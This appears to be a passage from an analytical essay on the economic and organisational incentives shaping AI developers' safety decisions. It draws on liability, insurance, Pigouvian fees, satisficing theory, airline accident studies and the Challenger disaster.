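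The odds that a company has to pay for harm depend on whether victims can find out who harmed them and prove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Its example is sexual images made without the subject's consent, which harm victims psychologically and socially. By contrast, The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* describes two disputes in which the victim and the source of the harm were obvious. Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in an AI-written search summary, and a court made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.

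Customers and reputation also give developers a reason to make models safe, because a business that loses money through a faulty model can change supplier. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces already add to the pressure from liability where a product harms its buyer or the risk is small, and that they discipline companies least over catastrophes that harm people other than the buyer. Trout also discusses how an AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. The developer that caused it would bear only part of that damage, because some would fall on careful competitors.

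If an employee resigns because the company launched too early, the developer counts that loss in full instead of multiplying it by the 2 per cent chance of an accident, because the employee leaves whether or not an accident follows. If an immediate release led staff worth 10 units to resign, its value after expected losses would fall from 80 to 70, below the 75 from waiting. The developer's loss from an accident would have to be 667 units larger to have the same effect. Investors who dislike delays give the developer a reason to release sooner.

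### Insurance

Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive for safety because the insurer pays after an accident, an effect economists call moral hazard. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, the developer gains nothing from preventing insured losses.

The result changes if the insurer can observe the developer's effort and charge for the risk that remains. A fair premium for cover of *K* is *p(s)K*, so the developer minimises *c(s) + p(s)K* and pays for risk before any accident. If the policy covered the whole social loss of 10,000, the premium would be 200 for an immediate release and 50 after the fixes. The developer would then be left with −100 or 30, the same as society.

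A developer that counts only its own losses wouldn't buy such cover voluntarily, since most of the money would protect other people. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore recommends compulsory insurance like that for nuclear power. Frontier developers alone would be liable, up to a limit, and victims would not have to prove carelessness (strict liability). Developers would still not count harm above the limit, but the limit makes the risk easier to insure.

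Insurers offer far less cover than the biggest AI developers want. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that these developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, while Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that cover at the scale developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, made before its planned share sale, that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

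One reason is that many AI losses may occur at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times, according to The Decoder, that insurers could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one provider's error. Insurers had also filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard wording that removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

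An uninsured developer still has good reason to avoid losses, because it bears them in full, up to everything it owns. But without insurance, nobody charges the developer for the risk of harm beyond that point, and no insurer with its own money at stake inspects its work. Insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how frequently a model errs, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit.

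### Why security gets more attention

A developer has more to lose from the theft of its model's weights than from many safety failures. It has spent heavily on training, and a competitor with a copy of the weights could offer a similar service without that expense. Even a developer that cared only about its own interests would therefore pay for good security.

Suppose a theft would do 10,000 of harm in total, including 3,000 to the owner. If effort costs the same as before, the owner would reduce the risk to about 0.5 per cent. That is still more than three times the best level for society, because the owner ignores most of the harm a thief could do after removing the model's safeguards.

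The gap may widen as a model ages. Once the developer sells something better, it loses little business if the old model is stolen, but the old model may be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. The cost model predicts weak protection for some weights that could still be used to do great harm. It also predicts too little spending against thieves who would use the weights quietly, since the developer keeps a copy and may never notice the theft or lose a customer over it.

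### Safety that customers will pay for

Many developers sell access to their models to other businesses, which then deal with the public. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety such a market produces when everyone maximises profit.

In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each agency. The agencies then add their own safety training and compete for travellers.

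An agency's cost per unit of output is *a + b/n^β*, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and *β* determines how fast training reduces them. The agency adds data until *βbA/n^(β+1)* equals the price of one more unit of data, where *A* is the sensitivity of the agency's profit to its cost per unit of output. This is the marginal condition above with *bA* in place of *L*. If *β* is 1, an agency with four times the accident costs uses twice as much data and has half the accident rate.

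The provider invests in safety because a safer model saves the agencies money, some of which it can recover through higher fees. It may still invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because the agencies keep the rest. The agencies would gain collectively by paying for more safety, but each negotiates separately. The agencies generally invest more in safety themselves than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from rivals. Fiercer competition can still reduce total investment by shrinking the profits that pay for it.

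Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the amount of safety stays the same, because the provider raises its fees to match. New liability raises investment in safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can prevent few of them, new liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, which lowers investment by reducing the return on safety too.

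This explains well why a developer would work to make a chatbot polite and accurate even when it isn't liable for the chatbot's mistakes. But it is a poor guide to disasters, which Tsoy deliberately leaves out to focus on smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Like the bank described earlier, the agencies also have little reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, such as a criminal's use of the same model to attack a hospital.

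### Developers that care about other people's losses

A developer might also count harm to others because it cares about them. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, study such a firm, although their subject is how it should price AI that replaces workers. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

The firm in this model values profit, household welfare and labour market stability. A monopolist that wants only profit sets its price *P* above its marginal cost *MC* according to Lerner's rule, *(P − MC)/P = 1/ε*, where *ε* measures how strongly demand responds to price. The socially minded firm replaces the 1 with a number *M* that reflects its other aims. Concern for total welfare lowers *M*, because cheap AI benefits more people, while concern about falling wages raises it.

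In Lehr and Restrepo's main scenarios, a firm that values welfare will give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy. They imagine an AI that could do each of 525 occupations at half the cost of the workers. A profit-maximising firm would at first charge about 32 per cent above cost, and a firm that also valued the total gain to the economy would charge about 15 per cent above cost. A firm that cared about profit and stable wages would at first charge more than the profit-maximiser, especially for AI that replaced low-paid workers. Social aims can therefore lead a firm to spread its technology faster or more slowly, depending on whether it values the total gain or stable wages.

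Lehr and Restrepo's results exclude existential risk, and they chose their exchange rate for illustration, without evidence of what any chief executive thinks. But an exchange rate is also useful for analysing the release decision. If a developer gives weight *w* to each unit of other people's losses, its effective loss is 1,000 + 9,000*w*. It waits for the fixes if *w* exceeds about 0.037, which means valuing a stranger's dollar at about four cents. At Lehr and Restrepo's rate of 50 cents, the effective loss is 5,500 and waiting is clearly better.

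This makes indifference to the public a less convincing explanation for a hasty release. The people who approve such a release may care a fair amount about strangers but believe that the accident is less likely, or less harmful, than their critics do. They may also give some weight to what users gain from having the model sooner.

### Charging for the harm

A public authority could make the developer count the harm it leaves out by charging it *p(s)(H − L)*, the expected loss to everyone else. The developer would then minimise *c(s) + p(s)H*, the total expected cost to society. Economists call this charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed the principle in 1920.

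In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) tries to design such a charge that needs no government to enforce it. A matchmaker would help competing AI companies share computing power, data and some research, and would charge a fee for each deal. The deal would make both companies more valuable, but they would deploy advanced AI sooner, leaving less time for safety research. The fee would cover the expected harm from the lost time, and the matchmaker would spend it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

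Kapelko assumes that after *τ* years of safety research a deployment is safe with probability *1 − e^(−λτ)*, where *λ* is the rate at which researchers learn. If cooperation multiplies the companies' combined value by *k*, and that value grows at rate *μ*, the deal costs about *2(k − 1)/μ* years of research. For a disaster that would do damage *D*, the fee is

*r = λe^(−λτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ × D*.

In an invented example, *λ* is 0.5, *τ* is two years, *k* is 1.05 and *μ* is 50 per cent a year. The deal uses up a fifth of a year, which lowers the chance of a safe deployment by about 3.7 percentage points, so the fee is 3.7 per cent of *D*.

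Companies would join voluntarily if the fee was less than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Kapelko expects both conditions to hold comfortably for large companies. But two companies worth $1 trillion each would gain $100 billion from the deal, and the fee would exceed that gain once *D* passed about $2.7 trillion. They would be right to refuse that deal, because its expected harm would outweigh its benefits. However, they would keep racing separately and the matchmaker would have no money for research, so a voluntary fee of this kind fails when the potential damage is largest.

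Kapelko proves that, under the model's assumptions, the research fund would eventually remove the conditions in which companies race to deploy AI at an expected loss. The proof requires that the research does little to make AI more capable. If too much of the research makes AI more capable, the scheme speeds up the race, and making more deals would not fix this. Kapelko also concedes that there is no accepted way to measure *D* or the other quantities in the formula, and compares the problem to estimating the social cost of carbon.

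### What a safety budget buys

The cost model treats safety effort as a single quantity, but a developer has to choose among many possible measures. The safety-usefulness model from Redwood Research describes that choice. In this model, people who want more safety can work on techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or on increasing the safety budget.

The model fits best when a reasonable developer is in a hurry. Such a developer may be weighing one danger against another. Redwood Research suggests that safety could then mean the probability that the developer's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, and usefulness could mean the probability that nobody else causes a catastrophe. Suppose a three-month delay would lower the risk from the developer's own AI from 2 to 1.5 per cent but raise the risk from others from 5 to 6 per cent.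 A developer that cared only about preventing catastrophe would still refuse the delay.

The essay concludes that faster progress can increase this developer's safety budget. If each further advance is worth less to it than the one before, a developer with a comfortable lead can give up more for safety. The effect is weaker in practice because advances reach competitors through products, new employees, conversations and hacking.

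The essay's other case is limited political will, in which employees or others bargain with a developer that cares less about the risks than they do. Usefulness then means whatever the developer wants, and safety means what the people bargaining with it want. Employees have the advantage of seeing whether the company keeps its word, and they can also produce evidence that changes the developer's mind.

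The model does not fit when the developer is instead trying to satisfy critics, assessors or regulators whose ideas of safety differ from its own. Legislators, for example, have to name measures in advance, choose ones that outsiders can verify, and get them past company lobbyists. A measure's political appeal may then matter more than its cost or its effect on risk. The essay's author thinks these cases are plausibly more important than straightforward bargaining.

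They also make the implied price of risk misleading. Suppose one developer spends 20 units on the most effective measures and lowers its risk by 1.5 percentage points, while another spends 20 units on a measure that impresses the press and lowers its risk by 0.9 points. The first has paid about 13 units per point and the second about 22. The second paid more per point because its spending also bought publicity, but an outsider would conclude that it values safety more.

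A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would lead developers to choose efficiently again, since they would look for the cheapest way to stay below it. The essay's author doubts that this will happen. He expects companies to run risks of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent a year, which regulators would find insane if they believed the figures. If a company reported that it was within a legal limit, he would almost certainly doubt its risk assessment before he questioned the limit.

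### Limited assets and missing data

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, and lawyers call it judgment-proof when the damages it owes exceed that amount. If the developer in the example were worth 1,200, no court could raise its loss to the 1,333 needed to make it wait. A disaster that did 10,000 of harm would cost it the same as one that did a million, since either would bankrupt it.

The problem is worst for start-ups and companies short of cash, because their owners have little left to lose and so have little reason to be careful. The largest developers have much more at stake. According to Hindustan Times, they could cover many liabilities, but specialist insurers put their potential exposure in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, and a major incident could overwhelm their reserves. Some industry officials have asked the American government to provide a backstop.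 That would protect victims, but a developer that expected a rescue would have even less reason to prevent an accident. The cap on assets is therefore a strong objection to relying on liability alone, but a weak objection to the price account, which predicts this neglect of very large harms.

The lack of data is a more serious problem for the account itself. A car insurer can study millions of accidents, whereas a developer may have released thirty models without a disaster. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of a clean record would still be 55 per cent. At 0.5 per cent per release, it would be 86 per cent. Thirty successes are therefore weak evidence about which risk is the true one, and the whole decision in the example depends on which it is.

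Insurers can work with limited data. Trout expects them to model the causes of AI accidents, as they do for nuclear power. The proposed liability scheme covers near misses as well as catastrophes, and near misses are more common and can expose the same faults. But insurers can't tell from near misses how often one would turn into a catastrophe, so the final estimate still depends heavily on judgement.

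That judgement may lean towards optimism. Trout finds signs of overconfidence in the industry, and of the winner's curse. If several developers estimate the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to launch, and the lowest estimate is also the most likely to be too low. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and so has a commercial interest in the case for insurance.)

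A developer could still follow a price based on a bad estimate. But if its estimate of the loss can change tenfold between meetings, the price account fits almost anything the developer does. The account is only worth testing if *p* and *L* stay reasonably stable between decisions, or if someone recorded them before the decision.

### Telling a price from a threshold

A single decision is not enough to identify which rule a developer follows. The decision to wait for the fixes is consistent with any *L* between 1,333 and 16,000, and also with a 1 per cent threshold. Changing the cost of the delay while keeping the risks the same would distinguish the two rules.

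The table covers three developers. One puts its loss at 2,000, one counts the whole social loss of 10,000, and one uses a 1 per cent threshold. Releasing now is always worth 100 and shelving is worth nothing.

| Value of release after fixes | *L* = 2,000 | *L* = 10,000 | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 60 | Release now | Wait | Wait |
| 20 | Release now | Shelve | Wait |

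When the value of the later release falls from 80 to 60, the developer that counts a loss of 2,000 releases immediately, because after expected losses an immediate release is worth 60 and a delayed one 50. The threshold developer and the developer that counts the whole social loss both keep waiting. A developer that keeps waiting at 60 might therefore have either a threshold or a high price on safety.

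If the later release is worth less than 25, no price on risk can justify waiting. A developer that released now with probability one quarter, and otherwise shelved the model, would run the same 0.5 per cent risk as one that waited and would gain 25 on average. Any developer that prices risk will therefore prefer to release now or shelve the model rather than wait. If a developer with the risk estimates in the example still waits when the later release is worth only 20, it is following something like a threshold rather than pricing risk.

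A switch is harder to interpret than a refusal to switch. A satisficer that wants a value of at least 70 would also abandon the delay if its value were 60, without putting a price on safety. A developer with a yearly risk budget might also switch if it had a better use for its remaining risk.

The cause of the fall in value matters too. If a competitor's launch makes the delay expensive, the developer may also decide that its own model adds less to the world's risk, which would change both sides of the comparison. A cleaner study would use a delay that became expensive for a reason unrelated to risk, such as a large customer's budget expiring at the end of the year.

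## The view that developers settle for good enough

Rules based on a price, a limit or a ranking all require someone to consider safety and commercial value together. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Simon's Pittsburgh colleagues Richard Cyert and James March described companies in which nobody does this. The book extends satisficing from a single person to a whole organisation. If their theory fits AI developers, a company can take a serious risk without anyone having compared it with the commercial gain.

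### A coalition with unsettled conflicts

Cyert and March treat a company as a coalition of managers, engineers, sales staff, investors and others who want different things. The members bargain over what the company does next but never agree on a single set of goals. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organisations, quotes their claim that a company's procedures for resolving conflict "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension". Cyert and March called this the quasi-resolution of conflict. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* uses quasi-resolution as one of four measures of how a firm behaves, along with uncertainty avoidance, problem-driven search and organisational learning.

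Companies keep working despite the conflict partly by giving each department its own goal, much as Simon had described. They also deal with conflicting goals one after another instead of weighing them together, which is called sequential attention. A company may cut costs until customers complain about quality, then improve quality until costs rise too far, without ever deciding what balance it wants. Spare money and staff, which Cyert and March called slack, also help to limit conflict. If a developer has more computing power than its next launch needs, the safety team and the product team can both run their experiments, and nobody has to decide whose matter more.

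Each goal has an aspiration level, as in Simon's theory, and Cyert and March proposed a formula for how it changes:

*Aₜ = αAₜ₋₁ + βPₜ₋₁ + γCₜ₋₁*.

Here *A* is the aspiration level, *P* is the organisation's own performance, *C* is the performance of comparable organisations, and the weights *α*, *β* and *γ* add up to 1. The formula has no term for how much harm a given level of performance causes, so under it, a company that has done slightly worse than it hoped will aim slightly lower next time, whatever the goal.

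When performance falls below the aspiration level, people look for a solution. They start near the symptom and close to what they already do, and stop once performance is back on target. Cyert and March also thought that organisations avoid uncertainty by reacting to problems as they arise instead of forecasting them. If they are right, a failed test or an angry customer would prompt more safety work at an AI company than an estimate that something might go wrong next year.

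*Content and process* cites studies in which companies reacted to poor performance on a lower-priority goal only when they were doing well on a higher-priority one. This resembles lexical priority, except that people focus on the higher-priority goal only until they reach its target. That goal also need not be safety.

### A launch date and a safety finding

Suppose a product team has promised to release a new model to customers on 1 March. The safety team's target is for testers posing as attackers to get dangerous instructions out of the model in at most 2 per cent of attempts. On 10 February, the testers succeed in 6 per cent.

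A developer that priced risk would now compare what each week of delay costs with how much harm it prevents. In Cyert and March's account, the finding prompts a narrower search for a way to lower the 6 per cent. The safety team adds a filter that blocks the kind of request that got through. The product team keeps working towards 1 March, because that date is the team's own goal and the work is on schedule. By 24 February the testers' success rate is 2.4 per cent. Somebody points out that the previous model was released at 2.3 per cent, the safety team agrees that this is close enough, and the launch goes ahead.

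The company might have reached 0.5 per cent by retraining the model and launching in April, but nobody drew up that plan or decided that five weeks of sales were worth the extra risk. Both teams did their jobs reasonably well, and an investigator who read the minutes would find no meeting at which anyone chose revenue over safety.

After the launch, the company turns its attention to sales. Customers complain that the filter blocks harmless questions, so the product team loosens it. In May a journalist gets the model to explain something dangerous, and the safety team tightens the filter again. The company could go back and forth for a year, with each team fixing a problem caused by the other's last fix.

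If the filter only brings the rate down to 5 per cent, the search has to widen, perhaps to a release for selected customers only or to a delay, and either would set back the product team. The two teams can't settle this between them, so the question goes up to executives who are responsible for both goals. On this view, people notice a trade-off mainly when the easy local fixes have failed. A moderately bad finding with a quick partial fix could leave more risk in the released model than a worse finding that forced the executives to choose.

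### Why fewer goals can work better

In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) used a computer simulation to test whether a company does better when everyone keeps all its goals in mind. They found that it can do worse if people can't weigh the goals against one another.

Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, split equally among four departments. Each choice contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to every goal, and the firm's performance on a goal is the average of the 24 contributions. In the simple version the decisions don't affect one another, while in the complex version there are 120 links between them. In each of 250 periods the firm tries reversing one decision, and it keeps the change only if at least one goal improves and none gets worse. They ran each experiment 250 times and averaged the results.

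Every firm starts at about 0.5. A simple firm with one goal rises to about 0.66, but with two goals it reaches only about 0.58, and with eight it stays at 0.5. With one, two or four goals, a complex firm does slightly better than a simple one, but with eight it also stays at 0.5.

A short calculation reproduces the results for the simple firm. Reversing a decision is as likely to hurt any one goal as to help it, so the chance that it helps all *G* goals is *(1/2)^G*. That is one in four for two goals and one in 256 for eight. The better of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, which is a sixth more than the average of a single one. One of the two choices is better on every goal with probability *(1/2)^(G−1)*, and only in those cases can the firm reliably end up with the better one. Its final performance is therefore

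*1/2 + (1/6)(1/2)^(G−1)*,

or 0.667 with one goal, 0.583 with two and 0.501 with eight. The firm with eight goals is stuck because nearly every possible change makes at least one of them worse.

Ethiraj and Levinthal then tried three ways of hiding some of the goals from the complex firm. They gave the whole firm one goal for the entire run, gave each department its own goals, or gave the whole firm one goal at a time and changed it every so often. They still judged the firm on the average of all its goals. Each method beat trying to satisfy every goal at once. The three did about equally well with four goals, but dividing the goals among departments worked best with eight. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu similarly changed its goal over time, concentrating on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expanding abroad.

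Some evidence also comes from real firms. According to *Content and process*, Obloj and Sengul (2020) found that the more goals a firm pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve on any one of them. This held for market share, costs and exports, but not for revenue or profit margins.

The simulation explains well why a sensible company would let its product team think about products and its safety team about safety, but it is a much weaker defence of the results. Ethiraj and Levinthal score a firm on the simple average of its goals, so 0.67 on revenue and 0.50 on safety counts the same as 0.585 on both. That may be acceptable for costs and delivery times, but not for a goal such as avoiding mass deaths. The model also treats making no changes as failure, whereas a safety team may want no change when the proposed one would make the product more dangerous.

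The goals in Ethiraj and Levinthal's main experiments are nearly unrelated, so progress on one does no systematic harm to the rest. When they looked separately at runs in which the goals conflicted, focusing permanently on one goal hurt the others, and switching between goals worked better. Speed and safety often conflict in AI development, so those runs are the relevant ones. The results also depend on managers being unable to add up a decision's effects on different goals. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that the problem would be trivial if managers could do this.

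A later model, in Strategic Management Society's *Moving from purpose to objectives to performance*, suggests that communication matters as well. It simulates firms whose managers each pursue either one objective or all of them. Giving each manager one objective works better if managers don't share their methods. If they share the practices that work, having every manager pursue all the objectives can work better, but only under particular conditions.

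### What airlines do after a crash

Airlines have to be both safe and profitable, and there are good records of how they do on both. Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, studied whether airlines change their fleets after accidents. An airline can replace aircraft of a model that has come to look unsafe with a more reliable model, but this is expensive because it usually sells the old aircraft at a discount and buys the replacements at a premium.

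Gaba and Greve used industry-wide data on passenger fleets and the accident records of airlines worldwide, counting only hull losses, which are accidents that leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. The main figures appear in *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, an INSEAD Knowledge article published by the business school where both work. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 per cent after a hull loss, and those with high profits by 29 per cent. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, the less profitable were 50 per cent more likely to sell than the more profitable. Less profitable airlines were also more likely to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was most hostile.

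These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of sequential attention, which predicts that an airline missing its profit target will deal with profit first and leave safety until later. But the poorer airlines reacted more strongly. Gaba and Greve argue that managers who fall short on several goals start to worry about the company's survival and prioritize whichever goal seems most important to it. A struggling airline might not survive another crash that a rich one probably would.

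*Content and process* describes a study by Rowley and colleagues (2016) of firms whose governance outsiders had rated. Firms with poor profits and a poor rating were the least likely to adopt the practices that would have improved the rating. A poor governance rating is embarrassing but rarely puts a company out of business. A company in financial trouble may therefore take more or less care over safety depending on whether its managers think an accident could put it out of business.

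Aircraft sales are an imperfect measure of concern for safety. Poorer airlines may sell because they need cash, or because they lose more passengers after a crash and need fewer planes. A general shortage of cash would not by itself explain why sales rise after an accident, but a loss of passengers might. A sale also may not make flying safer overall, since the buyer will usually keep flying the aircraft.

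### Accidents near the financial target

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* reports that Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) studied accidents at 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, during which federal investigators recorded 915 accidents. The investigators' definition covers death, serious injury and structural damage, so the accidents range from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a parked plane.

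Madsen compared each airline's financial performance with its target, which was roughly how well it had done recently. Accident risk was highest for airlines almost exactly on target. For every 10 per cent that an airline was above or below its target, an accident was 7 per cent less likely. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

The effect on any single passenger is tiny. A study that Madsen used found that a traveller could fly every day for about 35,000 years before dying in a crash, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk*. Madsen adds that the figure would still be more than 32,000 years if the risk were 7 per cent higher.

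Madsen's explanation, drawn from Cyert and March's theory, is that people who can just about reach a financial target take a few more risks or act a little less carefully, mostly without realising it. People far above or far below the target have less reason to. This is plausible, but accident records can't show what anyone was thinking. A crew that knowingly skipped a check to keep a flight on time would look the same in the data as one that forgot it.

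His finding may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether profits make airlines safer. If risk peaks at the target, studies that fitted a straight line could have found that safety improves with profits when most of their airlines were above the target, and that it worsens when most were below.

Madsen's results are compatible with Gaba and Greve's because Gaba and Greve measured an expensive decision that senior managers make after a crash, while Madsen measured the outcome of thousands of small decisions by staff from mechanics to schedulers. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve points out that lower-level employees may cut costs without fully seeing the effect on safety. Their superiors may suspect this and replace aircraft partly to compensate. An airline slightly below its target could therefore take more risks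 in its daily operations while its executives pay for a safer fleet.

The studies agree most about airlines in serious financial trouble, where one finds strong reactions to accidents and the other finds fewer accidents. Even there they agree only loosely, because INSEAD Knowledge also cites good evidence that safety records get worse when profits are low. For very profitable airlines, both findings can be true if those airlines have fewer accidents to begin with but react less to the ones they have. INSEAD Knowledge describes these airlines as generally ahead on safety. Neither study followed the same airline from its finances through its daily decisions to its accidents, so nobody has tested this combined explanation.

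### How standards slip

Safety standards can decline while nothing visibly goes wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one such case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed on a cold morning. Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the seals, which was never supposed to happen.

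In Vaughan's account, the engineers analysed the damage each time, found a reason to think that the seals would still hold, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Each decision set the standard for the next flight, so they gradually came to accept more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the usual explanation that managers under pressure knowingly broke the rules. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. They had to argue against years of their own written assessments that the risk was acceptable, and their managers overruled them.

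Cyert and March's formula can produce the same drift. Suppose a developer's limit for successful attacks on its models is 2 per cent, and the safety team approves each new model even though it exceeds the current limit by half a percentage point. If the next limit is set halfway between the old limit and the latest result, it rises by a quarter of a point with every release. After eight releases it has doubled to 4 per cent, although the team never approved a model that was more than half a point over the limit at the time.

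The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the company goes broke, the workload becomes unmanageable, or an accident happens. Managers push workers away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from the second by looking for easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move workers towards the third. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they often can't see how close an accident is until they have one.

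Rasmussen thought backup safeguards can make the problem worse. If a system has four layers of protection and someone switches one off to save time, nothing happens, because the other three still work. Different people may each switch off a different layer for reasons that make sense in their own work. An AI developer could lose its safeguards in the same way if one team shortened a test because the release would have a filter, while another relaxed the filter because the model had passed its tests.

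Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that near misses often reassure people when they ought to warn them that this is going on. In one experiment, people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission, whose questionable decisions were the same in every version of the story. They rated him much better if luck had saved the mission than if it had failed, and almost as well as if nothing had gone wrong. In another, people had to choose whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew that earlier drives through such weather had ended safely were more willing to take the risk.

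It is reasonable to become a little more confident after a safe outcome. Suppose a driver thinks the risk of disaster on every trip is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 20 per cent, an average of 12.5 per cent. After three safe trips, the driver should lower that average to about 10.6 per cent, which is rarely enough to make a trip worth taking if it wasn't before. A near miss should reassure people even less than an uneventful trip, because they also learn from it one way the system can fail.

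In later experiments with Matthew Cronin (2012), Tinsley and Dillon found that people became more careful if a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and less careful if it looked like one the system had withstood. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) then studied airlines, again from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning.

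### Predictions for AI developers

If AI developers settle for good enough, failed tests and public embarrassments should affect their safety work more than new estimates of risk. If a developer's own staff doubled their estimate of a danger, but there had been no incident or missed target, the developer might change very little. A developer that put a price on risk and weighed it against commercial value should respond to the new estimate at once.

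The view also predicts that developers will be least careful when they can only just reach an important target. For a young company, that target may more often be a launch date or revenue promised to investors than a yearly profit. A team two days from finishing on time has a strong reason to skip a test, while a team already three months late has much less to gain by it. Madsen suggested that regulators might concentrate on airlines close to their financial targets, and the equivalent for AI would be to look hardest at the final weeks before a launch.

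A developer's reaction to an accident should depend on how much its leaders fear for the company. If they think one more incident could drive away customers or investors, they will respond strongly even when money is short. If the company is rich enough to survive a scandal, or if an accident would hurt mainly strangers, the airline evidence gives less reason to expect a strong response. The price account also predicts that developers will neglect harm to strangers, but Gaba and Greve's result adds that two companies facing the same losses may react differently because one is already in trouble.

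Finally, if this view is right, a developer's standards should loosen after a run of uneventful releases. The written rules may stay the same while people get used to exceptions, so outsiders would have to compare the risk the developer accepted at each release to see the change. If that risk had risen, they would still need to know whether somebody had decided this deliberately, because a developer might have good reason to loosen early limits that it had learned were too strict.

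The comparison with airlines is weakest on accident data. Madsen could study 915 accidents because federal investigators log them carefully and even privately owned airlines have to disclose their finances. Outsiders have no comparable accident statistics for AI developers, and a misused AI model may do harm that nobody traces back to it. An airline may also fly the same type of aircraft for decades and learn its faults, whereas an AI developer replaces its products so often that last year's record may be a poor guide to this year's risk.

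Mature regulation also limits how far airlines can drift from safe practice. Madsen therefore thinks aviation is a conservative test, and that the effect could be larger in industries with less oversight. That is a reasonable guess, but he studied only airlines. Regulation also makes airlines notice their failures, so AI developers might respond less to accidents than airlines do because they can more easily miss them. The airline studies are good evidence that financial targets can affect safety in a large modern industry, but they don't measure the size of the effect in AI.

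### Whether settling is efficient

An economist could accept much of this description and deny that it shows any failure of rationality. At some point, the benefit of comparing plans further no longer justifies the time it takes. A satisficer with the right aspiration level can then do as well as an optimiser, as Simon recognised.

A simple case shows how. Suppose a developer drafts release plans one at a time, each draft costs staff time worth 2, and a plan's value after expected losses is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best the developer can do is to take the first plan worth at least *r*, where the expected gain from one more draft equals its cost:

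*(100 − r)²/200 = 2*.

This gives *r* = 80. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 80 would therefore use its time as well as possible, stopping after about five drafts on average.

Conflicting targets may be sensible too. The management scholar Steven Kerr had called it folly for organisations to reward one behaviour while hoping for another. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that modern organisations often need to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can help them do so. A developer might reward its product team for speed and rely on a separate safety team to object. Each team would then argue its side better than a single group trying to be fair to both.

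This reply is strong for everyday decisions, but it also implies that efficient rules of thumb become more demanding as the stakes rise, which outsiders can check. If the value of a plan could be anything up to 1,000 and a draft still cost 2, the best aspiration level would rise to about 937, and the developer would go through about 16 drafts on average instead of five. A developer that spent no longer on its most dangerous model than on a routine update would be hard to defend on these grounds.

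A company also needs some way to find an efficient rule of thumb. It can learn from thousands of sales how long to hold out for a better price, because it soon finds out when it has settled too early. It may get no such feedback about a disaster that happens once in a hundred releases, and the near-miss experiments suggest that people often learn the wrong lesson from the feedback they do get. It can't calculate the best rule either, because that would take the estimates and thinking time the rule was meant to save.

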